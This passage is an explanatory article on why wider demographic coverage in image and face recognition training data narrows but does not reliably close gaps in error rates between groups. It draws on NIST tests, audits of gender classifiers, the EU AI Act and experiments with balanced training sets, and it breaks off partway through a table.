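# Demographic coverage in computer vision datasets and why it does not guarantee fair performance

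## How image recognition learns and how its errors are counted

Image recognition is the use of software to answer questions about pictures, such as whether a mole looks malignant, where the pedestrians are in a street scene, or whether the face in front of a phone belongs to its owner. Nearly all current systems learn from examples, and many make more errors on some groups of people than on others. A group here means people who share a recorded attribute, such as an age band, a gender or a range of skin tones. A common remedy is to collect more varied examples until the dataset has coverage, meaning that every group of interest appears in more than token numbers. The hope is that a model with enough examples of everyone will work about equally well for everyone. Whether that hope is reasonable depends a good deal on what training optimises and which errors are counted.

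### Training on an average

Each image in a training dataset comes with a target label, the answer the model should give, such as "malignant" or "pedestrian". The model is a long calculation, usually a neural network, with millions of adjustable numbers called parameters. It takes in pixel values and produces a score for each possible answer. During training, the software runs a batch of images through the model, measures how far each answer is from its target label, and slightly adjusts every parameter to reduce the error. It repeats this cycle many thousands of times. The measure of error for a single image is called the loss, and it is larger for a confident mistake than for a hesitant one.

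What this procedure lowers is the average loss. Jo, Kim and Chae (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, give the standard statement. For n images x₁ to xₙ with target labels y₁ to yₙ, training looks for the parameters θ that minimise

(1/n) × [ loss(θ; x₁, y₁) + … + loss(θ; xₙ, yₙ) ]

This expression doesn't refer to who is in the picture, but its terms can be sorted by group. If group g supplies n_g of the n images, and the average loss on those images is L_g, then the expression equals the sum over all groups of (n_g/n) × L_g. Each group therefore counts in proportion to its share of the images. *BRIDGE the Gap* (2026), which concerns the automated scoring of students' responses, derives the same proportion for each group's influence on the parameters. High-scoring responses by English language learners made up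 less than 1% of its total, and they had almost no influence on the boundary the model learned for a high score. The same algebra applies to photographs. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018) had already concluded more generally, in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, that minority groups contribute less to the training objective and so tend to suffer higher loss.

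A small group can have little effect on the overall error rate, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a model makes errors on 2% of 900 images of group A and 20% of 100 images of group B. That is 18 errors plus 20, for an overall error rate of 3.8%, while the gap (the difference in an error rate between two groups) is 18 percentage points. If an adjustment lowers A's error rate to 1% and raises B's to 28%, the model makes 9 errors on A and 28 on B. The overall rate falls to 3.7%, even though the model now performs worse on group B.

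This argument holds only when there is a conflict between the groups. If a model can get every training image right, as large networks often can, no group has to lose for another to gain, and the weights hardly matter. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, trained a standard image network on 162,770 photographs of celebrities to tell blond hair from dark, with hair colour as the target label. Each photograph also had a group label, which records the group a person belongs to, in this case gender. The researchers did not give the network the group label, but used it afterwards to sort the results into four combinations of hair colour and gender. The smallest combination, blond men, had 1,387 photographs, less than 1% of the total.

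Training to minimize the average loss gave at least 99.9% accuracy on the training photographs in each of the four combinations. On new photographs, accuracy was 94.8% overall but 41.1% in the worst combination, below the 50% expected from random guessing on a two-way question. *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (2026) lists similar worst-combination figures, 42% and 47%, for the same type of network and the same photographs.

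So the network fitted its training photographs almost perfectly, but what it learned did not carry over to new faces in the small combination, plausibly because gender is a good clue to hair colour for most of the collection but a bad one for blond men. Sagawa and colleagues then added a strong penalty on large parameters, which stops a network from fitting everything, and the conflict between groups came back. Accuracy in the worst combination was 40.4% on the training photographs and 37.8% on new ones. With the penalty in place, they replaced the average loss with the loss of whichever combination was doing worst. This raised the worst combination's accuracy on new photographs from 37.8% to 86.7% and lowered overall accuracy by about two points. Without the penalty, the same replacement left the worst combination at 41.1%. Low weight in the average is therefore a real cause of gaps, but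 not the only one, and it may not be the cause in a network that can fit all its training images.

The experiment also shows why developers keep a training set, from which the model learns, separate from a test set of images it has never processed. The gap did not appear in the training photographs. Face datasets have to be split by person as well as by image. *Compatibility of Face Embeddings Across Deep Neural Networks* (2026), for instance, uses 70% of the people in a dataset for fitting and the other 30% for evaluation. Even then, the test images usually come from the same collection as the training images. Jo and colleagues note that the standard method assumes future images will follow the same distribution as the training data. A test set from the original collection cannot reveal a distribution shift, which is a difference between the images a model learned from and those it processes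 in use.

### Four tasks

The hair-colour experiment is an example of classification, in which the model gives one label to a whole image. A model that checks for skin cancer does the same when it labels a photograph of a mole "malignant" or "benign". It can err by labelling a malignant mole benign (a false negative) or a benign mole malignant (a false positive).

Detection means finding things in a scene, such as the pedestrians in front of a car. A detector draws boxes on the image and gives each one a confidence score between 0 and 1. Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, ran eight detectors on street scenes from 31 European cities containing 194,909 annotated pedestrians. They counted a pedestrian as found if the overlap between a detector's box and the annotated box was at least half of the total area the two boxes covered. The miss rate is the share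 of pedestrians the detector did not find. The best detector's miss rate was 1.2% when every box counted and 10.8% when only boxes with a confidence of at least 0.75 counted. ALFNet's rose from 7.2% to 60.6%. A miss rate is therefore hard to interpret without its confidence cut-off. Khoshkdahan and colleagues could compare groups on misses but not on false alarms, because a false alarm, such as a box around a lamp post, has no age or gender.

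The remaining two tasks concern faces. Verification means determining whether two photographs show the same person, as when a phone compares the face in front of it with the one its owner enrolled. Identification means searching a database for a face. For example, a police officer might search the force's custody photographs for a person seen in a still from a shop camera.

### Embeddings, similarity scores and thresholds

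A face recognition system must handle people who were not in its training set, so it cannot choose from a fixed list of names. Instead, its network turns each face into an embedding, a list of numbers that works like coordinates. In *UFPR-PEs*, Diano, Biesseck and colleagues (2026) tested a typical system on videos of Brazilian politicians. It takes a face cropped to 112 by 112 pixels and computes 512 numbers. According to *Data Synthesis with Diverse Styles for Face Recognition via 3DMM-Guided Diffusion* (2025), good training photographs should have high similarity among pictures of one person and low similarity between different people. A trained network should then place two new photographs of the same person close together, even if that person was not in its training set.

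To compare two faces the system computes a similarity score from their embeddings. The usual choice is cosine similarity: multiply the two lists number by number, add up the products, and divide by the lengths of the two lists taken as vectors. In symbols, for embeddings e₁ and e₂,

similarity = (e₁ · e₂) / (|e₁| |e₂|)

Two embeddings that point the same way score 1, and unrelated ones score near 0. The system declares a match when the score reaches a set threshold. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the best-known tests of face recognition software. Its *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) warns against reading a score of 0.8 as an 80% chance that the faces belong to one person. Some developers' scores run from 0 to 1 and others' from 300 to 10,000, so a threshold applies only to one algorithm, and often only to one version of it.

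The choice of threshold involves a tradeoff between two errors. The false match rate (FMR) is the share of pairs showing two different people that the system declares a match. The false non-match rate (FNMR) is the share of pairs showing the same person that it does not declare a match. Diano and colleagues paired 547,519 video frames with the official portrait of the same politician. Of these pairs, 44% scored 0.60 or more and 5% scored 0.30 or less, so a threshold of 0.60 would have rejected 56% of them, and one just above 0.30 about 5%. However, the lower threshold would also accept more pairs of different people. The table uses invented numbers for a single system, tested on 100,000 pairs of different people and 1,000 pairs of the same person.

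| Threshold | Different people declared a match | FMR | Same person not declared a match | FNMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 1,000 of 100,000 | 1% | 5 of 1,000 | 0.5% |
| 0.40 | 100 of 100,000 | 0.1% | 20 of 1,000 | 2% |
| 0.50 | 10 of 100,000 | 0.01% | 80 of 1,000 | 8% |

Real systems run at much lower false match rates than these. Biometric Update, a trade news site, reported that an algorithm from the company Iris ID had an FNMR of 0.0108 at an FMR of 0.000001 in one of NIST's categories. It failed to match about one same-person pair in 93 and wrongly matched one pair of strangers in a million.

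FMR also depends on which strangers are paired in the test. NIST pairs people of the same sex and of similar age and origin, because an algorithm is likely to confuse them. In NIST's database searches, false positives were perhaps 10 to 100 times rarer between people from different groups than within a group. Pairing strangers at random therefore produces a misleadingly low FMR.

A system normally applies one threshold to everybody because it cannot adjust the threshold to the person in the photograph. The two error rates at that threshold can still differ between groups, each for different reasons. According to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, false non-matches depend strongly on image quality, and they increase when dark skin is poorly lit or the camera is not adjusted for a very tall or very short person. Differences in false matches persist in good photographs. They arise when an algorithm's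 scores are higher for one group than for another, which can happen when the training images under-represent a group. Collecting a wider range of training images therefore addresses differences in false matches more directly than errors caused by poor image quality.

Searching a database multiplies the chances of a false match. The false positive identification rate (FPIR) is the share of searches for an absent person that return someone at or above the threshold. The true positive identification rate (TPIR) is the share of searches for a person who is present that return that person. If a search amounts to N separate comparisons, one for each entry in the database, then

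FPIR = 1 − (1 − FMR)ᴺ

which is close to N × FMR as long as that product is small. NIST works through the case of a casino with 500 known cheats in its database and an FMR of one in a million. The FPIR is then one in 2,000. With 10,000 visitors a day the casino should expect five false alarms daily. The strictest row of the table above would do far worse: at an FMR of 0.01%, a database of 10,000 faces would return somebody in about 63% of searches for a person who is not there. Raising the threshold brings FPIR down and takes TPIR with it. The formula is only a model, and NIST cautions that some search algorithms do not work by independent comparisons, so their rates have to come from actual searches.

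### What an error costs

On a phone, a false non-match is a nuisance because the owner has to try again or type the passcode. Apple's *Optic ID, Face ID, Touch ID, passcodes, and passwords* says a device requires the passcode after five failed attempts. A false match opens the phone to someone else. Apple puts the chance of this at less than one in a million for a random person in the population as a whole, but acknowledges that it is higher for twins, siblings who look like the owner and children under 13.

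In a skin cancer check, a false negative is more harmful than a false positive. A false positive leads to worry, an appointment and perhaps an unnecessary biopsy, but after a false negative, a patient with melanoma may put off seeing a doctor while the tumour grows. It is therefore sensible to set a threshold that allows a fair number of false positives. A group with a higher false negative rate is more exposed to the more dangerous kind of error.

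If a police search misses an offender who is in the database, that person may escape investigation, while a false positive can put an innocent person in jail. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that Alain Vizcay Osorio was arrested for check fraud in Kentucky in 2024 after a face recognition match. Prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he had not been at the bank. In November 2026 a federal judge let his lawsuit proceed, ruling that the US Constitution forbids an arrest based solely on an uncorroborated AI conclusion. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* reports over a dozen wrongful arrests linked to the technology in recent years.

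A false positive can harm someone other than the person on camera. If police search a database using a still of an unknown thief, the people at risk are those in the database who resemble the thief. If a live camera compares passers-by with a watchlist, the risk is mainly to the passers-by.

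## Why wider demographic coverage should help, and the evidence that it does

Developers who want to reduce a system's errors on one group usually start with the training images, and they often say they want a "diverse" dataset. That word can refer to at least three properties, and a dataset can have one without the others.

### Coverage, balance and representativeness

A dataset has coverage if it includes more than a token number of people from every group of interest, whatever each group's share of the total. It is balanced if every group appears in equal numbers, and representative if the groups appear in the same proportions as in the place where the system will be used.

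In a hypothetical skin clinic, 80% of patients have light skin, 18% medium and 2% dark. If fewer than 200 images of a group counts as a token number, three possible training sets compare as follows.

| Dataset | Light | Medium | Dark | Coverage | Balance | Representativeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4,000 | 900 | 100 | no | no | yes |
| B | 150 | 150 | 150 | no | yes | no |
| C | 3,000 | 1,500 | 500 | yes | no | no |

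Dataset A matches the clinic's patient proportions exactly but has too few images of dark skin. A dataset ten times larger with the same proportions would have enough. No dataset for this clinic could be both balanced and representative, because its patients do not fall into equal groups. How a dataset is judged also depends on which groups the developer counts. If all 500 images of dark skin in dataset C show men, the dataset covers dark skin and may well cover women, but it includes no women with dark skin, who are an intersectional group (a group defined by two or more attributes at once).

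Dataset creators are rarely this explicit. Zhao, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *Position: Measure Dataset Diversity, Don't Just Claim It*, reviewed 135 image and text datasets whose creators had presented them as more diverse. The creators of only 52.9% explicitly justified the need for diverse data. "Diversity" meant weather in some datasets, and clothing, ethnicity or the backgrounds of the annotators in others. Even weather had no standard set of categories, with one dataset using nine and another using three.

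Zhao and colleagues want dataset creators to treat diversity as social scientists treat any abstract quantity, by defining it, choosing something observable to represent it, and checking that the measurements are consistent and capture what the definition describes. Their case study is Segment Anything, a collection of 11 million images whose creators reported wide geographical diversity. The creators inferred each photograph's country from place names in its caption, so a caption mentioning "Georgia" could put a picture from the US state in the wrong country. Zhao and colleagues also reject the common belief that larger datasets are automatically more diverse. They do not accept a model's good results as proof of diversity either, since a model can improve by learning a shortcut. Such results were the evidence offered for 48.5% of the datasets. Two years later, according to *Dataset Diversity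 Metrics and Impact on Classification Models* (2026), it was still not always clear which definition of diversity a paper was using.

### What European law requires

Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act of 2024 makes some of these terms legal requirements for systems that the Act classes as high-risk, including remote biometric identification and many medical devices that use AI. Training, validation and test datasets must be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, "to the best extent possible", complete and free of errors for the system's purpose. They must have appropriate statistical properties, including for the people or groups on whom the provider intends the system to be used, and must take account of the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting of that use. Providers must also examine their data for biases that could endanger health, safety or fundamental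 rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and take measures to detect, prevent and mitigate them.

Article 10's requirement comes closest to representativeness. It doesn't require balance, a minimum number of images per group or equal error rates. Dataset A could plausibly pass as "sufficiently representative" despite its 100 images of dark skin, although the duty to look for biases might lead a careful provider to collect more.

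As of December 2026 these duties do not yet apply, because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed them. The date for the stand-alone systems listed in Annex III of the Act, which include remote biometric identification, moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The date for AI in products that already fall under EU safety legislation, such as medical devices, is 2 August 2028. A system already on the market by the relevant date comes under the rules only if its design later changes significantly. The exception is high-risk systems meant for public authorities, whose providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030.

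The same regulation replaced Article 10(5), which dealt with sensitive personal data, with a broader Article 4a. A developer cannot check coverage by ethnic origin without recording ethnic origin, which EU law otherwise protects closely. Article 4a lets providers process such data to detect and correct bias, but only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must keep it secure, withhold it from other parties and delete it once they have corrected the bias. The permission already applies, and it now extends to deployers and to providers of AI systems that are not high-risk.

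### The argument in six premises

The case for collecting more widely can be set out as follows.

1. A group's error rate is high because the model learned from few images of its members.
2. Adding images of that group lowers its error rate.
3. Enough added images bring the rate level with those of other groups.
4. The group labels are right, so developers know whose images they are adding.
5. The images of different groups are otherwise comparable, and their target labels are equally accurate.
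6. The collection resembles the place where the system will be used.

If all six hold, a system trained on a dataset with wide coverage should make errors at about the same rate for everyone.

Premise 1 is a claim about what causes the performance gap, while premise 2 is a prediction that adding images will reduce it. Suppose a clinic's camera exposes dark skin badly. Extra photographs from that camera might help a model handle poor exposure a little better, which would make premise 2 true even though the camera caused the gap. A researcher can test premise 2 by adding images of one group and changing nothing else. Testing premise 1 also requires evidence that a different group does worse when its images are the scarce ones.

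### Two audits of gender classifiers

The best-known evidence that wider coverage helps comes from software that labels a face "male" or "female". In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) first examined two datasets that researchers used to test face software, IJB-A and Adience. People with lighter skin made up 79.6% of IJB-A and 86.2% of Adience, while women with darker skin made up 4.4% and 7.4%, respectively. A system could fail on most of these women and still score well overall.

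Buolamwini and Gebru therefore built their own test set from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament. They chose Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden because these countries combined a high share of women in parliament with a wide range of skin tones. A dermatologist assigned each face to one of the six types on the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from the lightest skin (I) to the darkest (VI). Buolamwini and Gebru counted types I to III as lighter and IV to VI as darker. Each of the four combinations of gender and skin tone made up 21% to 30% of the portraits, close to an even split.

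They then ran commercial classifiers from Microsoft, IBM and Face++ on the portraits. Error rates reached 34.7% for women with darker skin (about 94 of 271) but at most 0.8% for men with lighter skin (about 3 of 385). The portraits had steady lighting and neutral or smiling expressions, so difficult photos can hardly explain a difference that large.

But these numbers do not show why the classifiers failed. Buolamwini and Gebru tested finished products, and the make-up of IJB-A and Adience only hints at what the companies had trained on. Skin tone also varied with country, since 86.2% of the African parliamentarians had darker skin, against 3.1% of the European ones. Any other difference between the two sets of portraits could therefore have contributed to the gap. Premise 1 predicts this result, but so do other explanations.

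Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test in August 2018. All three companies had released new versions within seven months of the first audit. The error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points across the companies, and the overall rate by 5.7 to 8.3 points. Raji and Buolamwini also tested two companies not named in the first audit. Amazon's classifier had an error rate of 8.66% overall and 31.37% for darker-skinned women, and Kairos's had rates of 6.60% and 22.50%.

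So a large gap could shrink within months without reducing overall accuracy. New data probably contributed. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021) write in *Representation Matters* that companies responded to the first audit by selectively collecting additional data. But each company released a whole new version, which could also have changed the network, loss, face detector or cut-off. The test portraits were available for download, so the companies could also have tuned their products to similar pictures. The results for Amazon and Kairos don't help identify the cause, because nobody had measured their classifiers on the portraits before. Isolating the effect of data would require two versions of one product that differ only in their training images, and no outside auditor had those.

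### Face recognition in the NIST tests of 2019

Face recognition is a different task from gender classification, although critics often cited the gender classifier results as evidence about it. In *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) tested face recognition itself for NIST. They ran 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people, taken from US police mugshots, applications for immigration benefits, visa applications and border crossings. The mugshot records listed race, and for the other collections the researchers used country of birth instead.

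False match rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10, and sometimes by more than 100. On the good-quality application photographs, false match rates were highest for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and lowest for people from Eastern Europe. They were also higher for women than for men, and higher for children and the elderly than for the middle-aged. False non-match rates differed much less, usually by a factor of less than 3.

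Several algorithms developed in China reversed the usual pattern, with low false match rates on East Asian faces. If East Asian faces were harder to tell apart, software from every country should have confused them more often. The photographs were the same for all the algorithms, so the difference must come from how developers built them, and the faces available to each developer for training are an obvious candidate. This is better evidence for premise 1 than the gender audits, because here the disadvantage varies with the developer. In NIST's announcement of the study, Grother called the results for algorithms from Asia "an encouraging sign" for more diverse training data, but he stressed that the study had not investigated causes. A developer in China may also have chosen its network and tuned its settings on East Asian faces, and the tests cannot separate the effects of these steps from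 the effect of training.

A shortage of training images cannot fully explain false non-matches, however. On mugshots, which police take with a standardised set-up, African American and white faces had the lowest false non-match rates. On the poorer border photographs, people born in Africa and the Caribbean generally had higher rates than others. The same algorithms, without retraining, produced both sets of results, and Grother and colleagues attribute the difference to image quality.

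McLaughlin and Castro (2020) of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a US think tank, quickly responded to the study's headline in *The Critics Were Wrong*. They argued that NIST accepts any algorithm developers submit, including experimental ones, and that buyers should care about the best algorithms. They examined 17 verification algorithms from the top 20 on NIST's leaderboard. With the threshold set so that white men had an FMR of 0.01%, more than half of the 17 had an FMR of 0.03% or less for Black men, Asian men and white women. At another threshold, seven showed no difference between those groups and white men. Grother and colleagues had themselves reported that some highly accurate algorithms had undetectable differences in false positives in database searches.

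McLaughlin and Castro are right that large gaps are not inevitable, and that a ratio can make a rare error sound common. In one of their examples, an algorithm's false match rate was 13 times higher for American Indian women than for white men, but still barely more than one per 10,000 comparisons. Their reply is weaker on how small differences affect searches. If comparisons are treated as independent, raising the false match rate from 0.01% to 0.03% raises the false positive identification rate for a database of 10,000 faces from about 63% to about 95%. The comparison at 0.03% also leaves out Black and Asian women, and NIST had found higher false positive rates among women.

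According to NIST, the most equitable search algorithms were also among the most accurate, but what this implies about training data is less clear. Their developers may have collected faces more widely, or they may have built a better algorithm that made fewer errors on everyone, which would shrink every gap without more images of the worst-served group. McLaughlin and Castro recommend diversifying datasets, citing the Chinese results, but the question remains open because of developers' trade secrets. Answering it takes experiments in which the researchers control the training images.

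### How a group's error falls as images are added

Rolf and colleagues ran experiments of this kind and summarised them in an equation. If a training set has n images in all and n_g of group g, then the group's error is approximately

error_g ≈ σ_g² × n_g^(−p) + τ_g² × n^(−q) + δ_g

The first term falls as the dataset gains images of the group itself, and the second falls as it gains images of anyone. The exponents p and q set how fast each term falls, while σ_g² and τ_g² set how much each contributes to the error. The last term, δ_g, is the error that remains however many images are added. If a developer trained a separate model for each group, other people's images would be irrelevant and τ_g would be zero. σ_g would be zero if group membership made no difference to the task, because images of other people would then reduce the group's error as much as images of its own members.

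To estimate these quantities for skin cancer, Rolf and colleagues trained a standard image network on many subsets of a public collection of lesion photographs. They divided the patients into those aged 55 and over and those under 55. They measured error as the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen benign lesion a higher malignancy score than a randomly chosen malignant one. The fitted exponents differed between the age groups. For the older patients the second term was practically zero, so adding photographs of younger patients did practically nothing to reduce their error. The younger patients benefited from photographs of both groups.

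The table applies the two fitted equations to three invented datasets.

| Images, 55 and over | Images, under 55 | Predicted error, 55 and over | Predicted error, under 55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 9.3% | 6.6% |
| 2,000 | 1,000 | 8.1% | 6.1% |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 9.3% | 5.9% |

Adding a thousand photographs of older patients lowers error for both groups and narrows the gap between them from about 2.8 points to 2.0. Adding a thousand photographs of younger patients lowers error only for the younger group, so the gap widens. This illustrates premise 2, that a group's own images lower its error. But the returns diminish quickly. With the older patients' exponent of 0.20, doubling their images cuts their error by about 13%, and halving the error takes 32 times as many images. Rolf and colleagues caution that a range of parameter values can fit the same results, so the table illustrates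 a pattern and shouldn't guide collection budgets.

Adding images of a group helps most when the dataset has few or none of them. In another experiment, Rolf and colleagues kept the size of the lesion dataset fixed and changed only the mix of ages. The error across all patients rose sharply once the share of older patients fell below 20%, but changed little over a wide middle range. Methods that give underrepresented groups extra weight in training, including the worst-group training that Sagawa and colleagues used on the celebrity photographs, helped most when a group was nearly absent. But they still helped less than a better mix of images.

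The equation also has a consequence for representativeness. Suppose p is the same for every group, and group g makes up a share γ_g of the population. The mix that minimises the average error over the whole population then gives group g a share of the images proportional to

(γ_g × σ_g²)^(1/(p+1))

In a population that is 90% group A and 10% group B, with equal σ, group B should supply 25% of the images if p is 1, and about 14% if p is 0.2, which is closer to the skin lesion results. Either way, a developer who cares only about average accuracy should collect more images of group B than a representative dataset contains, because an additional image of group B reduces that group's error more than an additional image of group A reduces group A's.

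Extra images can also make a model worse. The lesion collection combines several studies, and one of them, SONIC, supplied 7,401 of the 16,965 training images, all of benign lesions. When Rolf and colleagues left SONIC out, the model's chance of ranking a malignant lesion above a benign one rose from 89.0% to 90.5% for patients from the other studies. The equation assumes that more images never increase the error, so it would need a separate term for where the images came from to describe this result.

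### When a group's own images make no difference

Later experiments have found groups for which premise 2 barely holds. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) took models that had already learned a task and trained them further (fine-tuning). For each attribute, they made 11 equally sized datasets, with one group's share rising from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. The image tasks were to find fluid around the lungs on chest X-rays and to classify skin lesions. The attributes included age, sex and ethnicity, and technical ones such as the angle of an X-ray or the source of a photograph.

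Increasing a group's share of the training data from none to all changed the model's accuracy on that group by anywhere from nothing to about 14 percentage points. The chest X-ray model did equally well on older patients whether all or none of its fine-tuning images showed older patients, but the skin lesion model was almost 10% less accurate on photographs from one source if it had not been fine-tuned on any from that source.

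Alloula and colleagues also tested something close to premise 1. They checked whether groups that were scarce in the original training data gained more from extra images, and found no consistent relationship. Images of patients with medical support devices made up less than 20% of the original chest X-rays, yet adding more of them brought no improvement. The groups on which the original model did worst did not reliably gain more either.

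Their own explanation concerns what the model computes just before its final answer. At that point an image has become a list of numbers, much like a face embedding. If the lists for two groups overlap almost completely among images with the same target label, the rule that the model learns from one group will work for the other. If they lie apart, the model needs examples from both. Alloula and colleagues measure the separation by the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two groups give to any one set of lists. It runs from 0 for identical groups to 1 for groups that never overlap. They prove that if this distance is at most ε for each target label, and only the final step of the model changes, then switching to a different mix of groups satisfies

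|change in a group's accuracy| ≤ 2ε + |change in overall accuracy|

If the distance ε between two groups is 0.01 and overall accuracy stays constant, changing the mix of groups in the data can move a group's accuracy by at most two points. The bound quickly loosens as the distance grows. In a test where a model classified handwritten digits as odd or even, the distance between low and high digits was 0.17, which would allow a change of 34 points. Even where the bound is too loose to be useful, the experiments support the link between distance and sensitivity to the mix. The digit model coped with an ink colour that was absent from fine-tuning, but its accuracy dropped sharply on digits that were absent. Across the medical images and a set of online comments, groups that were further apart were also more sensitive to their share of the data.

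Demographic groups tended to lie closer together than groups defined by how the images were taken. Alloula and colleagues confirmed that this matters in practice by fine-tuning two large chest X-ray models, each pretrained on more than a million images. Balancing gender or race in the fine-tuning data had little effect, while balancing the viewing angle or imaging procedure raised average accuracy across the groups by about three points.

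These results fit the equation of Rolf and colleagues better than they may seem to. A group whose own share makes no difference has a σ_g close to zero, which means that more images of any group would help it about equally. The results do not show that a model can do without the group altogether, because the models in the main experiments had already been trained on images of every group before fine-tuning. When the researchers trained models from scratch, the effects on the loss were up to ten times larger. The total number of images also stayed fixed, so adding images of one group meant removing images of another. Alloula and colleagues leave to future work the case most like a real collection drive, in which a developer keeps all the old images and adds new ones.

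Alloula and colleagues recommend measuring the separation between groups before paying for more data, and spending first on the attributes where it is large. The measured separation depends on how finely the developer divides people. A model whose performance does not change with the mix of "white" and "non-white" patients in its training data could still do badly on one ethnic group within the "non-white" category. They also warn that developers could use such findings as an excuse not to invest in data for marginalised groups.

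## Why equal numbers of images do not give equal accuracy

Premise 3 of the argument for wider collection is that adding enough images of a group brings its error rate level with other groups' rates. Training on equal numbers of images from each group is a natural test of this premise, because it removes any difference in quantity. Researchers have run this test on face recognition many times since 2020. Balancing the training set often narrowed the gap in error rates but rarely closed it, and some of the most even results came from deliberately unbalanced sets.

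### Men and women in 42 trainings

In *How Does Gender Balance In Training Data Affect Face Recognition Accuracy?*, Albiero, Zhang and Bowyer (2020) used two collections of photographs from the web, VGGFace2, in which 41% of the images showed women, and MS1MV2, in which about a third did. They made seven training sets from each collection: the full collection, a balanced version made by randomly removing men, and five smaller sets of equal size with 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% men. They trained the same type of network on every set with three different losses. Softmax loss trains the network to pick the right person out of everyone in the training set, and combined margin loss trains it to do so by a margin. Triplet loss compares a face with another photograph of the same person and with one of a different person.

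Albiero and colleagues trained 42 networks and tested each on three other datasets. They split one of these, MORPH, by race, which gave four results per network. They measured accuracy as the share of same-person pairs that the network matched at a false match rate (FMR) of 0.001%. Networks trained on the balanced versions of the full collections were more accurate for men than for women in 22 of 24 comparisons. One of the two exceptions was a tie in which the network failed on almost everybody.

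The combined margin loss and MS1MV2 gave the highest accuracy overall. The table shows this combination's accuracy on the white people in MORPH, using the five smaller training sets.

| Share of men in training | Men's pairs matched | Women's pairs matched | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90.9% | 97.7% | 6.8 points, women ahead |
| 25% | 98.6% | 97.6% | 1.0 |
| 50% | 99.2% | 97.5% | 1.8 |
| 75% | 99.2% | 96.5% | 2.7 |
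| 100% | 99.5% | 94.9% | 4.6 |

With equal numbers of images of men and women, the network failed to match about 0.8% of men's pairs and 2.6% of women's, so the false non-match rate was over three times as high for women. The gap was smallest when men made up 25% of the images, both on this test and on the other three. (The paper's abstract wrongly says the gap was smallest with more men than women.) Average accuracy was highest with either 50% or 75% men, so the mix with the smallest gap was not the most accurate overall.

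More images of women did not always help women either. Training on men alone gave the highest accuracy for men in 20 of 24 cases, but training on women alone gave the highest accuracy for women in only 6. In the most extreme case, replacing a quarter of the women in an all-female training set with men raised accuracy on African American women from 63% to 78%. After training on women alone, even the best combination matched 35% of men's pairs and 19% of women's on IJB-B, a test set of difficult web images. Something other than the number of training images must make women's pairs in that test harder to match, and hairstyle is one possible cause.

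Yet balance often helped. In Albiero and colleagues' 24 comparisons, the balanced version of a collection gave a smaller gap than the full version in 16 and a larger one in 7. With softmax and VGGFace2, the gap for African Americans fell from 21 points to 10. Women's accuracy rose from 70% to 85%, although the researchers had only removed photographs of men. An earlier study from the same group, *Analysis of Gender Inequality In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2020), also found that balanced training reduced the difference between men and women on one test set but did not remove it.

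The accuracy gap between two groups can shrink even as accuracy falls for the group that was behind. On IJB-B, balancing MS1MV2 cut the gap between men and women from 27 points to 18 for the most accurate loss function, but only because men's accuracy fell more, from 52% to 40%, while women's fell from 26% to 22%.

The best ratio depends on the task and on whether the developer counts people or images, and only a test can find it. Cherepanova, Reich and colleagues (2022), in *A Deep Dive into Dataset Imbalance and Bias in Face Identification*, tested database searches instead of pairs, checking whether the closest face to a test photograph belonged to the same person. They trained on 70,000 images of 3,967 celebrities and varied the share of men. As in the skin lesion experiments of Rolf and colleagues, the largest changes came when a group was absent or nearly so. Once a gender made up about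 10% of the people, each further person added less. The gap closed at about 10% men and 90% women, far from the 25% men that worked best for Albiero and colleagues. When Cherepanova and colleagues kept the numbers of men and women equal and varied how many photographs each person had, the accuracies were closest with about 20% of the images showing men.

### Eighty-nine racial mixes

Gwilliam, Hegde and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Common Assumptions to Mitigate Racial Bias in Face Recognition Datasets*, did a similar experiment with race. They drew 89 training sets from a balanced dataset of people categorized as African, Asian, Caucasian or Indian. Each set had 5,000 people and 18 photographs per person, and only the mix of categories changed. They tested how accurately each trained network could tell whether two photographs showed the same person. They measured unevenness as the variance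 of the accuracies for the four categories, which is zero when all four are equal.

The table shows Gwilliam and colleagues' results for four of the mixes, using a network trained with ArcFace, a widely used margin loss. The first column lists the shares of African, Asian, Caucasian and Indian people, in that order.

| Training mix (%) | African | Asian | Caucasian | Indian | Average | Variance |
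|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 / 25 / 25 / 25 | 71.7 | 71.7 | 80.7 | 75.3 | 74.8 | 13.5 |
| 30 / 23 / 23 / 23 | 73.0 | 71.8 | 79.3 | 75.2 | 74.8 | 8.2 |
| 100 / 0 / 0 / 0 | 78.9 | 71.1 | 77.3 | 76.7 | 76.0 | 8.8 |
| 25 / 75 / 0 / 0 | 71.5 | 70.2 | 72.1 | 70.4 | 71.0 | 0.6 |

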